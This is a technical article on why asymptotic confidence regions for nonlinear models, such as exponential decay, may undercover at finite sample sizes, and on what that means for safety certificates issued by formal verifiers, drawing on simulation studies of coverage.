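# Finite-sample versus asymptotic confidence regions for nonlinear parameter estimation

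## What does a safety verifier need from a confidence region?

Parameter estimation means choosing the unknown constants in a mathematical model, such as the rate of a chemical reaction, so that the model reproduces measured data. Measurements contain noise, so a second dataset from the same system would give a somewhat different estimate. A confidence region accounts for this uncertainty by giving a set of parameter values that remain plausible given the data. For nonlinear models, the usual regions reach their stated reliability only as the amount of data grows without limit, while a smaller family of methods guarantees it at every sample size. The difference matters greatly when the region is given to a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove a system safe for every parameter value in a set.

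### The model and a running example

The data consist of n pairs (x_t, y_t), and the model assumes

y_t = f(x_t; θ*) + w_t,  t = 1, …, n.

Here f is a known function, x_t is an input or a measurement time, w_t is noise, and θ* is the true parameter, a short, unobserved vector. For any candidate θ, the residual ε_t(θ) = y_t − f(x_t; θ) is the difference between the measurement and the model's prediction. At θ = θ* the residuals equal the noise, and much of what follows uses this fact.

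Nonlinear least squares picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared residuals. Kieffer and Walter (2013), in *Guaranteed characterization of exact non-asymptotic confidence regions in nonlinear parameter estimation*, note that several parameter values may fit equally well, or that the search may stop at a local minimum. Even a single, well-fitting estimate needs some measure of its reliability. Kieffer (2017), in *Guaranteed characterization of exact non-asymptotic confidence regions in parameter estimation*, points out that 1.2345 ± 10⁻⁴ and 1.2345 ± 10³ are quite different results.

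"Nonlinear" here means nonlinear in the parameters. The model θ₁ + θ₂x² + θ₃ sin x curves in x but is linear in its parameters, because it is a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights, so least squares has a closed-form solution. Exponential decay at an unknown rate is nonlinear in that rate, and its least-squares fit generally has no closed-form solution.

Kieffer and Walter's example is exactly that decay:

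y_t = a·exp(−b·t) + w_t.

The simulated data consist of 64 measurements taken 0.1 s apart, from t = 0 to 6.3 s, with a* = 2, b* = 0.2 and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The model is linear in a and nonlinear in b. The noise-free signal falls from 2 to about 0.57 over this period.

Suppose the system is safe only if a·exp(−10b), the noise-free output at ten seconds, stays below some limit. Its true value is 2·exp(−2) ≈ 0.271, so the system is safe for any limit above that. Ten seconds is 3.7 s after the last measurement, so the output there must be extrapolated. An error of 0.01 in b shifts the predicted output by about 10%, while the same error in a shifts it by only half a percent.

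### Coverage and test inversion

A confidence region is produced by a rule R that maps each dataset to a set of parameter values. Its coverage at θ is the probability that this set contains θ, over repeated datasets generated with θ fixed as the true parameter. Once the 64 measurements have been taken, the computed set either contains (2, 0.2) or it doesn't, so "95%" describes how often the rule produces a set containing the true parameter over many datasets. The nominal level is the coverage claimed for a method, which may differ from its actual coverage.

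Coverage alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a rule ignores the data and returns the entire parameter space with probability 0.95 and the empty set otherwise. It has exactly 95% coverage.

The standard way to build a more useful region is to invert a test. For each candidate θ₀, one tests the hypothesis that θ₀ generated the data, using a test that rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. The region is the set of all θ₀ that the test does not reject. It contains the true parameter θ* exactly when the test of θ* does not reject, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. Coverage therefore depends only on the test at θ*, while the size of the region depends on how well the tests reject other values.

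The decay example shows how little approximation this needs. If the analyst knows that the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.01, the sum of squared residuals at (a*, b*) divided by 0.01 follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 83.7 with probability 5%. The region containing every pair (a, b) whose sum of squared residuals is at most 0.837 therefore has 95% coverage with 64 points, despite the model's curvature in b.

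Regions built this way can be empty, disconnected or unbounded. In roughly 3.5% of datasets, no pair (a, b) passes the chi-squared test, so the region is empty. In another of Kieffer and Walter's examples, a two-compartment model, the region splits into two pieces because swapping two of the rate constants leaves the output unchanged. Moreira and Schlemper (2026), in *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification*, recomputed published intervals for how strongly consumption responds to interest rates. For the United States, one valid test gave an empty set and another gave the whole real line, while the conventional interval ran from −0.09 to 0.20, with nothing to indicate a problem.

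### From coverage to certificates

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that a property proved on a model carries over to the real system only if the model accounts for every deviation between the two. Verification therefore needs more than a least-squares fit, which describes a system well on average. When parameters are uncertain, the property must be proved for a whole set of models. In *Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems*, Schön, van Huijgevoort and colleagues (2022) seek one controller that meets a specification with at least a chosen probability for every θ in a set Θ. They assume that Θ contains the true parameter, and note that such a set could come from Bayesian identification or non-asymptotic confidence sets.

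Call a verifier sound if it issues a certificate for a set only when every θ in the set makes the system safe. A sound verifier may still fail to reach a verdict. A false certificate is one issued for a system that is in fact unsafe. Then:

*If R has coverage of at least 1 − α and the verifier is sound, the probability of a false certificate is at most α.*

Suppose the verifier issues a certificate for R and R contains θ*. The verifier is sound, so the system is safe at θ* and the certificate is true. A false certificate can occur only when R does not contain θ*, which happens with probability at most α.

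The probability that at least one certificate is false is at most α, even if an engineer chooses the property after seeing the region or checks fifty properties against it. A certificate can be false only when the region misses θ*, and that event is the same for every property. The bound is often loose, since a region can narrowly miss θ* and still lead to a true certificate. If the region is empty, "safe for every θ in the set" holds vacuously, so a verifier that accepts empty sets will certify any property. The probability of false certificates from empty regions is already included in α, but it would be wiser to have the verifier refuse empty regions.

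The bound does not determine what share of certificates are false. If 900 of 1,000 designs are unsafe and each design is verified with a 95% region, up to 45 unsafe designs can be expected to get certificates. If the verifier certifies only 45 of the 100 safe designs, half of all certificates could be false.

In *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015) apply the same reasoning to software. They model a program as a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and estimate the unknown probabilities from logs. A formula then turns intervals for those probabilities into an interval for a property of the program, such as the share of web requests that a cache can answer. They prove that the coverage of the input intervals carries over to the resulting interval.

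The proof above relies on three facts that must also hold in a real application. Coverage must be at least 1 − α at the sample size used. The verifier must receive all of R, or a set containing it. And the coverage must hold for the process that produced the data, so the assumptions behind it must be true of the system.

### Why separate intervals are not enough

The proof also requires R to contain the whole vector θ*. Analysts often report a separate 95% interval for each parameter, but the box formed by these intervals can contain θ* in fewer than 95% of datasets. Each interval misses its parameter in up to 5% of datasets, and the box misses θ* whenever any interval misses. If the misses are independent, the box's coverage can be as low as 0.95² ≈ 0.90 for two parameters and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 for ten. Without independence, the coverage for ten parameters is only guaranteed to be at least 0.50.

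Raising the confidence level of each interval corrects the joint level. Calinescu and colleagues use √0.95 ≈ 97.5% for each of two intervals to get 95% jointly, because their intervals for different states are independent. In the decay example, the intervals for a and b are not independent because both come from the same 64 points. Two 97.5% intervals still give at least 95% jointly, since the probability that either one misses is at most the sum of their individual miss probabilities, which is no more than 5%.

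A box also fits this problem poorly. Raising a partly cancels the effect of raising b on the curve, so the data tend to be consistent with pairs in which both are high or both are low. The safety requirement is most at risk where a is high and b is low, a corner of the box that a joint region would largely exclude.

Choosing the inputs' confidence levels after seeing the data can invalidate the proof of coverage for the combined interval. Calinescu and colleagues first obtained a 95% interval of 0.0195 to 0.0461 for a quantity required to be at least 0.02, which was inconclusive. They then searched over ways of dividing the error between the inputs and found a narrower interval, 0.0208 to 0.0449, which met the requirement. But their proof assumes fixed levels, and they chose the levels using the same observations. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for the second interval,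 though the actual loss of coverage may be small.

### Coverage at the sample size in hand

Most confidence regions for nonlinear models come with a theorem about the limit of infinite data, and these theorems vary in strength. In *Can we have it all?*, Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025) define these levels of strength. Below, R_n is the region computed from n observations, and P_θ is probability when θ is the true parameter.

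- Pointwise asymptotically valid: for every θ, lim inf P_θ(θ ∈ R_n) ≥ 1 − α as n → ∞.
- Uniformly asymptotically valid: lim inf of the *worst* coverage, inf_θ P_θ(θ ∈ R_n), is ≥ 1 − α as n → ∞.
- Finite-sample valid: P_θ(θ ∈ R_n) ≥ 1 − α for every n and every θ.

Finite-sample validity implies uniform validity, which implies pointwise validity, but neither converse holds. Under pointwise validity, each θ has some sample size beyond which coverage is close to nominal, but that size may depend on θ and may have no upper bound across θ. So an engineer who doesn't know θ* can't tell whether 64 points, or even 64 million, are enough.

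For a component that fails with unknown probability p, the textbook 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate in n trials. This interval is pointwise valid for every p strictly between 0 and 1. But if no failures occur, it shrinks to the single point 0, which misses p and implies that the component never fails, about the worst kind of error for safety. With p = 0.001 and n = 100, this happens in about 90% of datasets, so coverage is below 10%. Coverage cannot reach 95% until n is about 3,000, or about 30,000 if p = 0.0001, and the required n grows without bound as p approaches 0.

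Nonlinear regression has the same problem. Cheng (2008), in *Robust Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression under Weak Identification*, studied least squares for y = β·g(x, π) + noise, which is the form of the decay model with a as β and b as π. When β = 0, π has no effect on the output, so no amount of data can identify it. When β is close to zero, π is nearly as hard to estimate, and how close is too close depends on n. For any n, some values of β can leave coverage below nominal. For one choice of g, the worst-case coverage of a nominal 95% interval tended to 53%. *Estimation and Inference with Weak, Semi-strong, and Strong Identification* (2012) extends this kind of analysis to a broad class of estimators, including maximum likelihood. *Adaptive confidence sets in L^2* (2011), on estimating unknown densities, describes one of its own pointwise results as "not useful for statistical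 inference" because the n from which coverage holds depends on the unknown density.

In the decay example, leaving the sensor on past 6.3 s adds points where the signal has nearly vanished. Even an endless record would contain only finite information about a and b, so the estimate would never converge to the true value. A limit theorem can apply only if the extra data come from denser sampling or repeated runs.

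Uniform validity is much better. Regions with this property are called "honest", and *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) explains that they are desirable because the sample size that suffices no longer depends on the unknown model. Derumigny and colleagues show that uniform validity can be converted into a finite-sample guarantee at any slightly lower level. The worst-case coverage exceeds that level once n reaches some n*, so the guarantee holds for a procedure that returns the whole parameter space for n below n* and the original region otherwise. However, a limit theorem shows only that n* exists, without giving its value, so a verifier can't rely on the original region at n = 64 until someone works out a number for n*.

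Many applications use asymptotic confidence regions even though they lack finite-sample guarantees. *From Data to Predictive Control* (2024), which presents a method for designing robust controllers, treats the usual ellipsoid around the estimate as a valid description of the uncertainty, but states that this is in general true only under identifiability conditions and in the limit of large data. In *Finite Sample Analysis of Distribution-Free Confidence Ellipsoids for Linear Regression*, Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024) likewise note that, in the linear case, such ellipsoids have no strict guarantee at finite samples without strong assumptions on the noise.

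### The whole set, and true assumptions

Test inversion defines a region by a condition on each θ, which a computer must convert into a set that a verifier can use. The usual method is to test the points of a grid and keep those that pass. Moreira and Schlemper compared grid search with exact or tightly controlled inversion in 158 specifications from five well-known economic applications. In more than 40% of them, a widely used grid routine was wrong about whether the set was bounded, and grids also missed separate pieces. If θ* lies in a missed piece, the certificate does not cover it, even though the original region contains it. An outer approximation, a computed set proved to contain the whole region, preserves the bound of α and only makes the result somewhat more conservative.

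Many verification methods, including that of Schön and colleagues, require Θ to be a bounded polytope. But Moreira and Schlemper cite a 1997 theorem of Dufour's that where identification can be arbitrarily weak, an interval that is always bounded has a confidence level of zero. In the decay model, if a may be arbitrarily close to 0 and b may be any real number, no rule that always returns a bounded set can guarantee coverage, so the bound has to come from outside the data. Kieffer and Walter search only the square in which a and b both lie between 0 and 5. That is reasonable for many physical systems, but the safety certificate then also depends on the true parameters lying in that square.

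Assumptions about the noise are harder to judge. Kieffer notes that the conditions behind the classical methods are difficult to check from residuals when data are plentiful and impossible to check when there are only a few points, which is when an asymptotic region is least trustworthy. The methods he favours need weaker noise conditions (independence and distributions symmetric about zero), but they still require the system to belong to the model set. If the real decay is not exponential, no pair (a, b) is the true parameter, so a region has nothing to cover. Lützow and colleagues keep an imperfect nominal model and add sets of possible disturbances, as small as they can make them, until the enlarged model accounts for the recorded behaviour. Their probability bounds apply to behaviour not yet seen and do not require a true θ.

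## How are the standard regions built, and why are they valid only in the limit?

The two most common confidence regions both start from the least-squares estimate θ̂, which minimises S(θ) = Σ ε_t(θ)². The Fisher-information ellipsoid contains the values within a few standard errors of θ̂. The likelihood-ratio region contains the values that fit the data almost as well as θ̂. For a linear-in-parameters model with Gaussian noise, the two regions are identical and their coverage is exact. For a nonlinear model they differ, and in general both reach their nominal coverage only as the sample size n goes to infinity.

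### Deriving the ellipsoid

Let J(θ) be the n × p Jacobian, where p is the number of parameters and the entry in row t and column j is ∂f(x_t; θ)/∂θ_j. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the data's probability density, viewed as a function of θ) equals −S(θ)/(2σ²) plus a constant, so least squares and maximum likelihood give the same estimate. The gradient of the log-likelihood, called the score, is J(θ)ᵀε(θ)/σ². Its covariance matrix at θ* is the Fisher information, J(θ*)ᵀJ(θ*)/σ², which gives the ellipsoid its name. The four-step derivation also works for non-Gaussian noise, as long as the w_t are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and finite variance.

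The first step is consistency, meaning that θ̂ converges to θ* as n grows. *Nonlinear Least-Squares Estimation* summarises Jennrich's 1969 proof. The proof assumes a closed and bounded parameter set, a continuous f, and inputs for which the average squared difference between any two candidate curves converges to a limit that is zero only when their parameter values are equal. Wu (1981), in *Asymptotic Theory of Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation*, showed that no estimator is consistent unless the total squared difference between the curves for any two different parameter values grows without bound. The decay example fails this condition if the extra data come only from leaving the sensor on. Consistency describes only the limit, so even where it holds, the estimate at n = 64 may still be far from θ* or in a different valley of S.

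Next comes a Taylor expansion. The score is zero at the minimum, so J(θ̂)ᵀε(θ̂) = 0. Expanding the left side around θ*, where the residuals equal the noise, gives

0 = J*ᵀw − (J*ᵀJ* − H)(θ̂ − θ*) + remainder.

Here J* is J(θ*), w is the vector of noise values, and H = Σ w_t ∇²f(x_t; θ*) is a noise-weighted sum of the second derivatives of f. The derivation drops both H and the remainder. The remainder is of second order in θ̂ − θ*, so it is negligible only if θ̂ is already close to θ*. H has mean zero and grows like √n while J*ᵀJ* grows like n, so its relative size shrinks only as data accumulate. In the decay example, the diagonal entry of J*ᵀJ* for b is 583 and the matching entry of H has a standard deviation of about 10, so dropping H typically changes that entry by about 2%. What remains is

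θ̂ − θ* ≈ (J*ᵀJ*)⁻¹J*ᵀw.

This is the formula for the error in linear regression, with J* in place of the table of inputs. Gallant (1982), in *Nonlinear Statistical Models*, bases the theory on this analogy and justifies it by showing that the neglected error is of smaller order than 1/√n.

The third step is the central limit theorem. The right-hand side above is a weighted sum of independent noise terms. With Gaussian noise it is Gaussian at every n. With other noise it becomes Gaussian only in the limit, provided that no few data points dominate the sum. If J*ᵀJ*/n also converges to an invertible matrix Q, then √n(θ̂ − θ*) converges in distribution to N(0, σ²Q⁻¹), and

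(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ*ᵀJ*(θ̂ − θ*)/σ²

converges to a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. Gallant admits that the conditions on identification and invertibility are tedious to verify and that "few would bother to do so". His advice is to watch for obvious violations and trust numerical trouble in computing θ̂ to reveal the subtle ones. That is sensible for everyday data analysis, but it is a weak basis for a safety certificate.

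The last step deals with the fact that J* and σ² are unknown. The analyst replaces them with Ĵ = J(θ̂) and s² = S(θ̂)/(n − p), which consistency justifies, again only in the limit. The ellipsoid is then the set of θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀĴᵀĴ(θ − θ̂) ≤ s²·χ²_p(1 − α),

where χ²_p(1 − α) is the value that a chi-squared variable with p degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. A common variant uses p·F_{p,n−p}(1 − α) in place of χ²_p(1 − α), where F is the corresponding value for the F distribution. The variant is slightly larger because it allows for the error in s². At the 90% level with two parameters and 64 points, the two thresholds are 4.61 and 4.78.

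Szentpéteri, Kovács and Csáji (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models*, give the chi-squared form for models in which some parameters enter linearly and others nonlinearly, as a and b do in the decay model. They warn that such ellipsoids give "a false sense of security" at finite sample sizes, and that even proving that the limiting distribution exists can be hard for complex models. The usual theorem also holds θ* fixed as the sample grows, so it gives only pointwise validity. *Score-based confidence intervals for variance-covariance parameters in linear mixed models* (2026) describes pointwise validity as often misleading when the true parameters are near the edge of the allowed set.

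### The ellipse in the decay example

For the decay model, the two columns of J are exp(−bt) and −a·t·exp(−bt). Summing over the 64 measurement times at the true values gives

J*ᵀJ* ≈ [23.5, −90.1; −90.1, 583].

Inverting this matrix and multiplying by σ² = 0.01 gives approximate standard errors of 0.032 for a and 0.0065 for b, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two estimates. The 90% ellipse, centred on the true values for illustration, is

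23.5(a − 2)² − 180(a − 2)(b − 0.2) + 583(b − 0.2)² ≤ 0.046.

The ellipse extends 0.069 either side of a = 2 and 0.014 either side of b = 0.2. A real dataset would give an ellipse of about the same size and tilt, centred on θ̂.

The tilt matters for the safety question. The predicted output at ten seconds is at most 0.303 over this ellipse and 0.322 over the smallest box that contains it, compared with a true value of 0.271. A verifier could therefore certify a limit of 0.31 from the ellipse but not from the box. The highest output on the ellipse occurs at about a = 1.96 and b = 0.186, where a is below its true value, because the output depends much more on b.

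### Deriving the likelihood-ratio region

The likelihood-ratio region comes from a theorem in Wilks's (1938) *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses*. Under regularity conditions, and if θ* lies in the interior of the parameter space, 2(ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*)) converges to a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, where ℓ is the log-likelihood. Textbooks usually assume independent and identically distributed observations, as do the lecture notes *A likelihood ratio test for nested composite hypotheses* (2003). In regression each y_t has its own mean, so the result needs the same conditions on the inputs as the ellipsoid.

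With Gaussian noise of known variance, the statistic is (S(θ*) − S(θ̂))/σ². Substituting the approximation for θ̂ − θ* into the sums of squares gives

S(θ*) − S(θ̂) ≈ wᵀPw and S(θ̂) ≈ wᵀ(I − P)w, with P = J*(J*ᵀJ*)⁻¹J*ᵀ.

The matrix P projects the noise vector onto the p directions in which the predictions can move when the parameters change slightly. For Gaussian noise, wᵀPw/σ² is chi-squared with p degrees of freedom, wᵀ(I − P)w/σ² is chi-squared with n − p, and the two are independent. Dividing each by its degrees of freedom and taking the ratio cancels the unknown σ² and leaves an F distribution. Solving for S(θ) gives the usual form of the region:

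S(θ) ≤ S(θ̂)·(1 + p/(n − p)·F_{p,n−p}(1 − α)).

In the decay example at 90%, the factor in brackets is 1.077, so the region contains every pair (a, b) whose sum of squared residuals is within 7.7% of the minimum. Applying Wilks's theorem directly with unknown σ² gives a factor of exp(χ²_p(1 − α)/n), which is 1.075 here. Both regions are bounded by contours of the sum of squared residuals, at slightly different levels.

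The chi-squared region from the previous section also limits S(θ), but its limit is fixed and requires knowing σ. At 90% the limit is 0.789. S(θ̂) averages about 0.62, so in a typical dataset the chi-squared region lets S(θ) exceed its minimum by 0.17, compared with 0.048 for the likelihood-ratio region. This makes the chi-squared region nearly twice as wide in each direction, which helps explain why people accept the likelihood-ratio approximation.

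The ellipsoid assumes that S is quadratic around θ̂, whereas the likelihood-ratio region uses the actual values of S and can therefore bend. Like other regions built by inverting a test, it can also be unbounded or split into disconnected pieces, though Gallant thinks neither is common in applications. *Constructing Exact Confidence Regions on Parameter Manifolds of Non-Linear Models* (Arutjunjan, Schäfer and Kreutz, 2022) says it is often sensible to keep only the points connected to the best fit. Discarding the other pieces can only lower the coverage, so a verifier should not accept the smaller region without a separate argument.

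The region also loses no coverage if the search for θ̂ stops at a local minimum. S is higher there than at the global minimum, so the threshold rises and the region grows. An ellipsoid, by contrast, would be centred in the wrong place.

### Changing the parameters

An engineer might describe the decay by its time constant τ = 1/b instead of its rate b. Both describe the same curves, so S takes the same value at b = 0.2 as at τ = 5. A curve's value of S determines whether it belongs to the likelihood-ratio region, so the region contains the same curves under either description. The curves in the ellipsoid can change, because it relies on a linear approximation in the chosen parameters, and a function that is linear in b is not linear in 1/b. Pazman (1992), in *A Classification of Nonlinear Regression Models and Parameter Confidence Regions*, states both results as a proposition.

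With the noise in the running example, the difference is small. If the noise were five times larger, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 90% ellipse in (a, b) would allow rates from 0.130 to 0.270, while the ellipse in (a, τ) would allow time constants from 3.26 to 6.74, or rates from 0.148 to 0.307. The maximum output at ten seconds would be about 0.48 over the first ellipse and 0.40 over the second. From the same model and data, a verifier would then certify a limit of 0.45 if the engineer used the time constant and refuse it if the engineer used the rate. At most one of these ellipses can have exactly 90% coverage, unless the true curve never lies in one but outside the other, and the asymptotic theory gives no reason to prefer either.

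Comparing the ellipsoid with the likelihood-ratio region helps to check the linear approximation. Huang and He (2024), in *Nonlinear Regression Analysis*, simulated the Michaelis–Menten model of enzyme reactions, b₁x/(b₂ + x), and found that the two regions had clearly different shapes at n = 50 and more similar ones at n = 100. They regard a large difference as a sign that the approximation is inadequate. In one of Gallant's examples, with 30 simulated points and four parameters, the 95% interval for a nonlinear function of two parameters was 0.1680 to 0.2011 by linearisation and 0.1669 to 0.2009 by likelihood ratio. Such close agreement suggests that the model is nearly linear around θ̂, but both methods still rely on θ̂ being near θ*.

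### What linearity provides

Suppose the predictions are Φθ, where Φ is a fixed matrix of known functions evaluated at the inputs. The Jacobian is then Φ at every θ, so it is the same at θ̂ as at θ*. The second derivatives of the predictions are zero, which removes H and the remainder. The approximations in both derivations therefore become exact, and S is exactly quadratic. The ellipsoid with the F threshold and the likelihood-ratio region become the same set, and if the noise is independent and Gaussian with constant variance, its coverage is exactly 1 − α for every n greater than p.

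The proof requires the noise condition because with other noise the F distribution generally holds only in the limit, even for a straight line. It also requires the inputs to be fixed, or at least independent of the noise. In a model that predicts the next output from earlier ones, Φ contains past noise, so the projection P depends on w and the proof fails, even though the model is linear in its parameters.

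Geometry explains why nonlinearity removes exactness. Each θ gives a vector of n predictions, and these vectors form a p-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space. Least squares finds the point on the surface nearest to the data. If the surface is flat, Pythagoras's theorem splits the squared length of the noise into the two independent parts used above. If it is curved, the split is only approximate, and the distribution of S(θ*) − S(θ̂) depends on where θ* lies on the surface. No single F threshold is then correct for every θ*, and coverage can be above or below the nominal level.

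The surface can also be flat while the parameters are spaced unevenly on it. An example is a straight line written as θ₁ + (θ₂ + θ₁²)x, which becomes an ordinary linear model if we treat the whole slope as one parameter. Pazman calls such models intrinsically linear. The likelihood-ratio region is still exact for them because it does not depend on the parameterisation, but the ellipsoid is not exact. Pazman warns that the ellipsoid can overstate the confidence. The decay model is not intrinsically linear, since no change of parameters makes its surface flat.

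*Bond strength uncertainty quantification via confidence intervals for nondestructive evaluation* (2025) draws the same distinction for an engineering problem, noting that coverage proved for a linear model does not carry over to a nonlinear model linearised at the estimate. Avoiding the linearisation removes one approximation, but it remains unclear whether the resulting set is valid in finite samples for every nonlinear model.

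### Two meanings of "exact"

Some authors call likelihood-ratio regions "exact confidence regions", which can mislead readers looking for a guarantee. Huang and He explain that the name refers to the contours of S, which involve no approximation, and that the coverage of these regions is generally unknown. Arutjunjan and colleagues use "exact" for regions that treat all the parameters jointly and assume no simplified shape. Their method traces the region's boundary accurately, but its confidence level still comes from Wilks's theorem. Kieffer and Walter instead use "exact" to mean exact coverage at a finite sample size, which is the meaning relevant to the bound on false certificates.

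Arutjunjan and colleagues observe that a small sample changes only the confidence level of a given contour, not its shape. They suggest compensating by choosing a larger region, which would work if we knew how much larger it had to be. In the decay example, we could accept pairs within 10% or 15% of the minimum instead of 7.7%, but Wilks's theorem does not show which of these is enough for 90% coverage at n = 64.

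### Profile likelihood and higher-order corrections

Often only one parameter matters, and the others are nuisance parameters. The profile likelihood is computed by fixing the parameter of interest at each candidate value, refitting the others, and recording the best fit. For b in the decay model, refitting a at each b is an ordinary linear regression. The interval contains every b whose best fit is close enough to the overall minimum. Because the interval is meant to cover b alone, the threshold has one degree of freedom instead of two. At 90%, this lowers the threshold from 4.61 to 2.71 and the half-width from 0.014 to about 0.011. Combining this interval with a similar one for a would bring back the problem of joint coverage.

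Profile intervals can be asymmetric, depending on the data, and they often perform better than intervals based on a normal approximation. The documentation of the software package *NoLimits.jl* (2026) recommends them for estimates near the edge of the parameter space and notes that they can reveal parameters that the data barely constrain. Computing them requires many repeated fits. In simulations with 500 observations, *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error* (2026) found coverage of 96.5% for the profile interval and 82% for the standard asymptotic one. However, the threshold for the profile interval also comes from a limit theorem.

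Higher-order methods make the approximation itself more accurate. Brazzale and Davison (2008), in *Accurate Parametric Inference for Small Samples*, work with the likelihood root r, the signed square root of the profile likelihood-ratio statistic. Treating r as a standard normal variable gives probabilities with an error of order n^(−1/2). They replace it with

r* = r + (1/r)·log(q/r),

where q is a correction computed from the model's derivatives at the observed data. For continuous data, this reduces the error to order n^(−3/2). For several parameters at once, they describe an adjustment by Skovgaard to the likelihood-ratio statistic that behaves much better in small samples. An older correction by Beale, which Pazman describes, multiplies the threshold by a factor based on the curvature of the surface.

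These corrections can make a large practical difference. At n = 64, n^(−1/2) is 0.125 and n^(−3/2) is 0.002, although the actual error is the rate multiplied by a factor that depends on the model and on θ*. Brazzale and Davison even prefer approximations to exact methods for logistic regression, where the data are discrete and they consider exact methods too conservative and fragile. That preference makes sense when the aim is coverage close to 95%. A verifier needs coverage of at least 95%, so it can accept a conservative region but not one with 94.8% coverage. Guaranteeing coverage from a rate requires a numerical bound on the unknown factor, and *Bounds for the Asymptotic Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio* supplies an explicit bound of this kind for independent and identically distributed data.

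## How badly can the standard regions fail at real sample sizes?

To measure coverage by simulation, an experimenter fixes the true parameter value θ*, the measurement points and the noise distribution, generates many datasets, computes a region from each and counts how many regions contain θ*. Published coverage for nominal 95% regions ranges from almost exactly 95% down to 66%, and falls as low as 15% when the data contain outliers. Differences in the number of data points account for surprisingly little of this range.

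### Intervals for single parameters

*Diagnostics for Linearization Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression* (Chen and Jennrich, 1995) tested the usual linearisation interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. It used 40 parameters from 14 textbook models, with Gaussian noise and 1,000 fits for each coverage figure. For 35 of the parameters, coverage was between 93.5% and 96.6%, close to what simulation error alone would produce. For the other five, it was 89.8%, 86.3%, 85.1%, 84.1% and 83.2%.

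Two of the datasets have the same power-law model, θ₁x^θ₂. The interval for θ₁ had 95.5% coverage in the dataset with five points and 86.3% in the one with 43. The parameter θ₁ is the height of the curve at x = 1. The five points lie between x = 4 and x = 25, but the 43 points lie between x = 50 and x = 180, so estimating θ₁ from the larger dataset requires a long extrapolation, and the estimates are strongly skewed.

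The lowest coverage, 83.2%, was for a growth-curve parameter of about 50,000. When Chen and Jennrich rewrote the curve in terms of that parameter's logarithm, coverage rose to 95.7%. Converting the logarithm's interval back gives an asymmetric interval for the original parameter with the same coverage, so the low coverage came entirely from making the interval symmetric on the original scale.

They also devised a way to predict such failures with little computation. The analyst moves the noise-free data slightly in the direction that changes the estimate fastest, refits the model, and measures how far the standardised error departs from a straight line. The resulting index gave a predicted coverage of 88.3% for the power-law parameter and 85.7% for the growth-curve parameter. In 39 of the 40 cases, the prediction was within about 2.2 simulation standard errors of the measured coverage. In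 practice, the analyst has to compute the index at θ̂ because θ* is unknown.

Peddada and Haseman (2005), in *Analysis of Nonlinear Regression Models*, simulated a harder case from toxicology, the Hill model of dose and response, b·x^d/(c^d + x^d). Here b is the maximum response, c is the dose that produces half of it, and d controls the steepness. They used five doses from 0 to 125, with 3, 10 or 20 animals at each dose. The lowest coverage was 66%, for b, with three animals per dose and true values b = 25, c = 125 and d = 1.5. Because c was the highest dose tested, the data showed only the lower half of the curve, and b had to be extrapolated.

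More animals helped only slowly. With d = 1 and the same b and c, the nominal 95% intervals had these coverages:

| Animals per dose | Maximum response b | Half-maximum dose c | Steepness d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 71% | 98% |
| 10 | 85% | 82% | 99% |
| 20 | 89% | 86% | 98% |

Even with 100 animals in total, coverage of the first two intervals stayed below 95%. But when the maximum response was 100 and the half-maximum dose was 50, three animals per dose gave 91% to 93% coverage for all three parameters. Peddada and Haseman also cite Simonoff and Tsai's 1986 simulations of three nonlinear models, in which coverage was as low as 75% without outliers and about 15% with them.

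For a verifier, an interval with 66% coverage raises the bound on false certificates from the advertised 5% to 34%.

### Joint regions

Linearisation does worse on the joint regions that a verifier usually needs. Donaldson and Schnabel compared the standard methods in a 1987 Monte Carlo study. Boggs and Donaldson (1989), in *The Computation and Use of the Asymptotic Covariance Matrix*, summarise the study as showing that linearisation intervals for single parameters seem reasonably good in practice, but joint ellipsoids can be very inadequate. Regions bounded by likelihood contours are fairly accurate but take much more computation. One reason ellipsoids do worse than single-parameter intervals is that they must have roughly the right extent in every direction at once.

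The gap between the approximate and exact regions widens as models gain parameters. In *Comparison of exact and approximate simultaneous confidence regions in nonlinear regression models*, Furlan and Mortarino (2018) fitted the Bass model, which describes how a new product or technology spreads, to 35 years of Algerian gas production and 27 years of Austrian solar heating capacity. For each fit, they compared the 95% ellipsoid with Hartley's region, which has exact coverage if the noise is independent and Gaussian with constant variance. With three parameters, the ellipsoid contained 71% of the exact region for gas and 44% for solar. With six parameters, it contained 6% for gas and 33% for solar.

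In the six-parameter solar fit, 98% of the ellipsoid lay inside the exact region, but it left out two-thirds of that region. In the gas fit, only 10% of the ellipsoid lay inside the exact region, so the two regions mostly covered different parameter values.

Two regions can overlap poorly and still each contain θ* in 95% of datasets, so Furlan and Mortarino also simulated 1,000 series for each setting to measure coverage. The ellipsoid and the exact region had nearly the same coverage with two parameters, but the ellipsoid's coverage fell further below the exact region's as the number of parameters and the noise increased. The exact region's coverage also fell as the noise grew, which Hartley's theorem rules out under its assumptions. Something in the simulated data or the computation must have departed from those assumptions, but Furlan and Mortarino do not explain the drop. I trust the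 direction of these results more than their size.

Their later study, *Comparison among simultaneous confidence regions for nonlinear diffusion models* (Furlan and Mortarino, 2020), again found that the ellipsoid's coverage drops rapidly even with a moderate number of parameters, and that the coverage of bootstrap regions is also below the nominal level.

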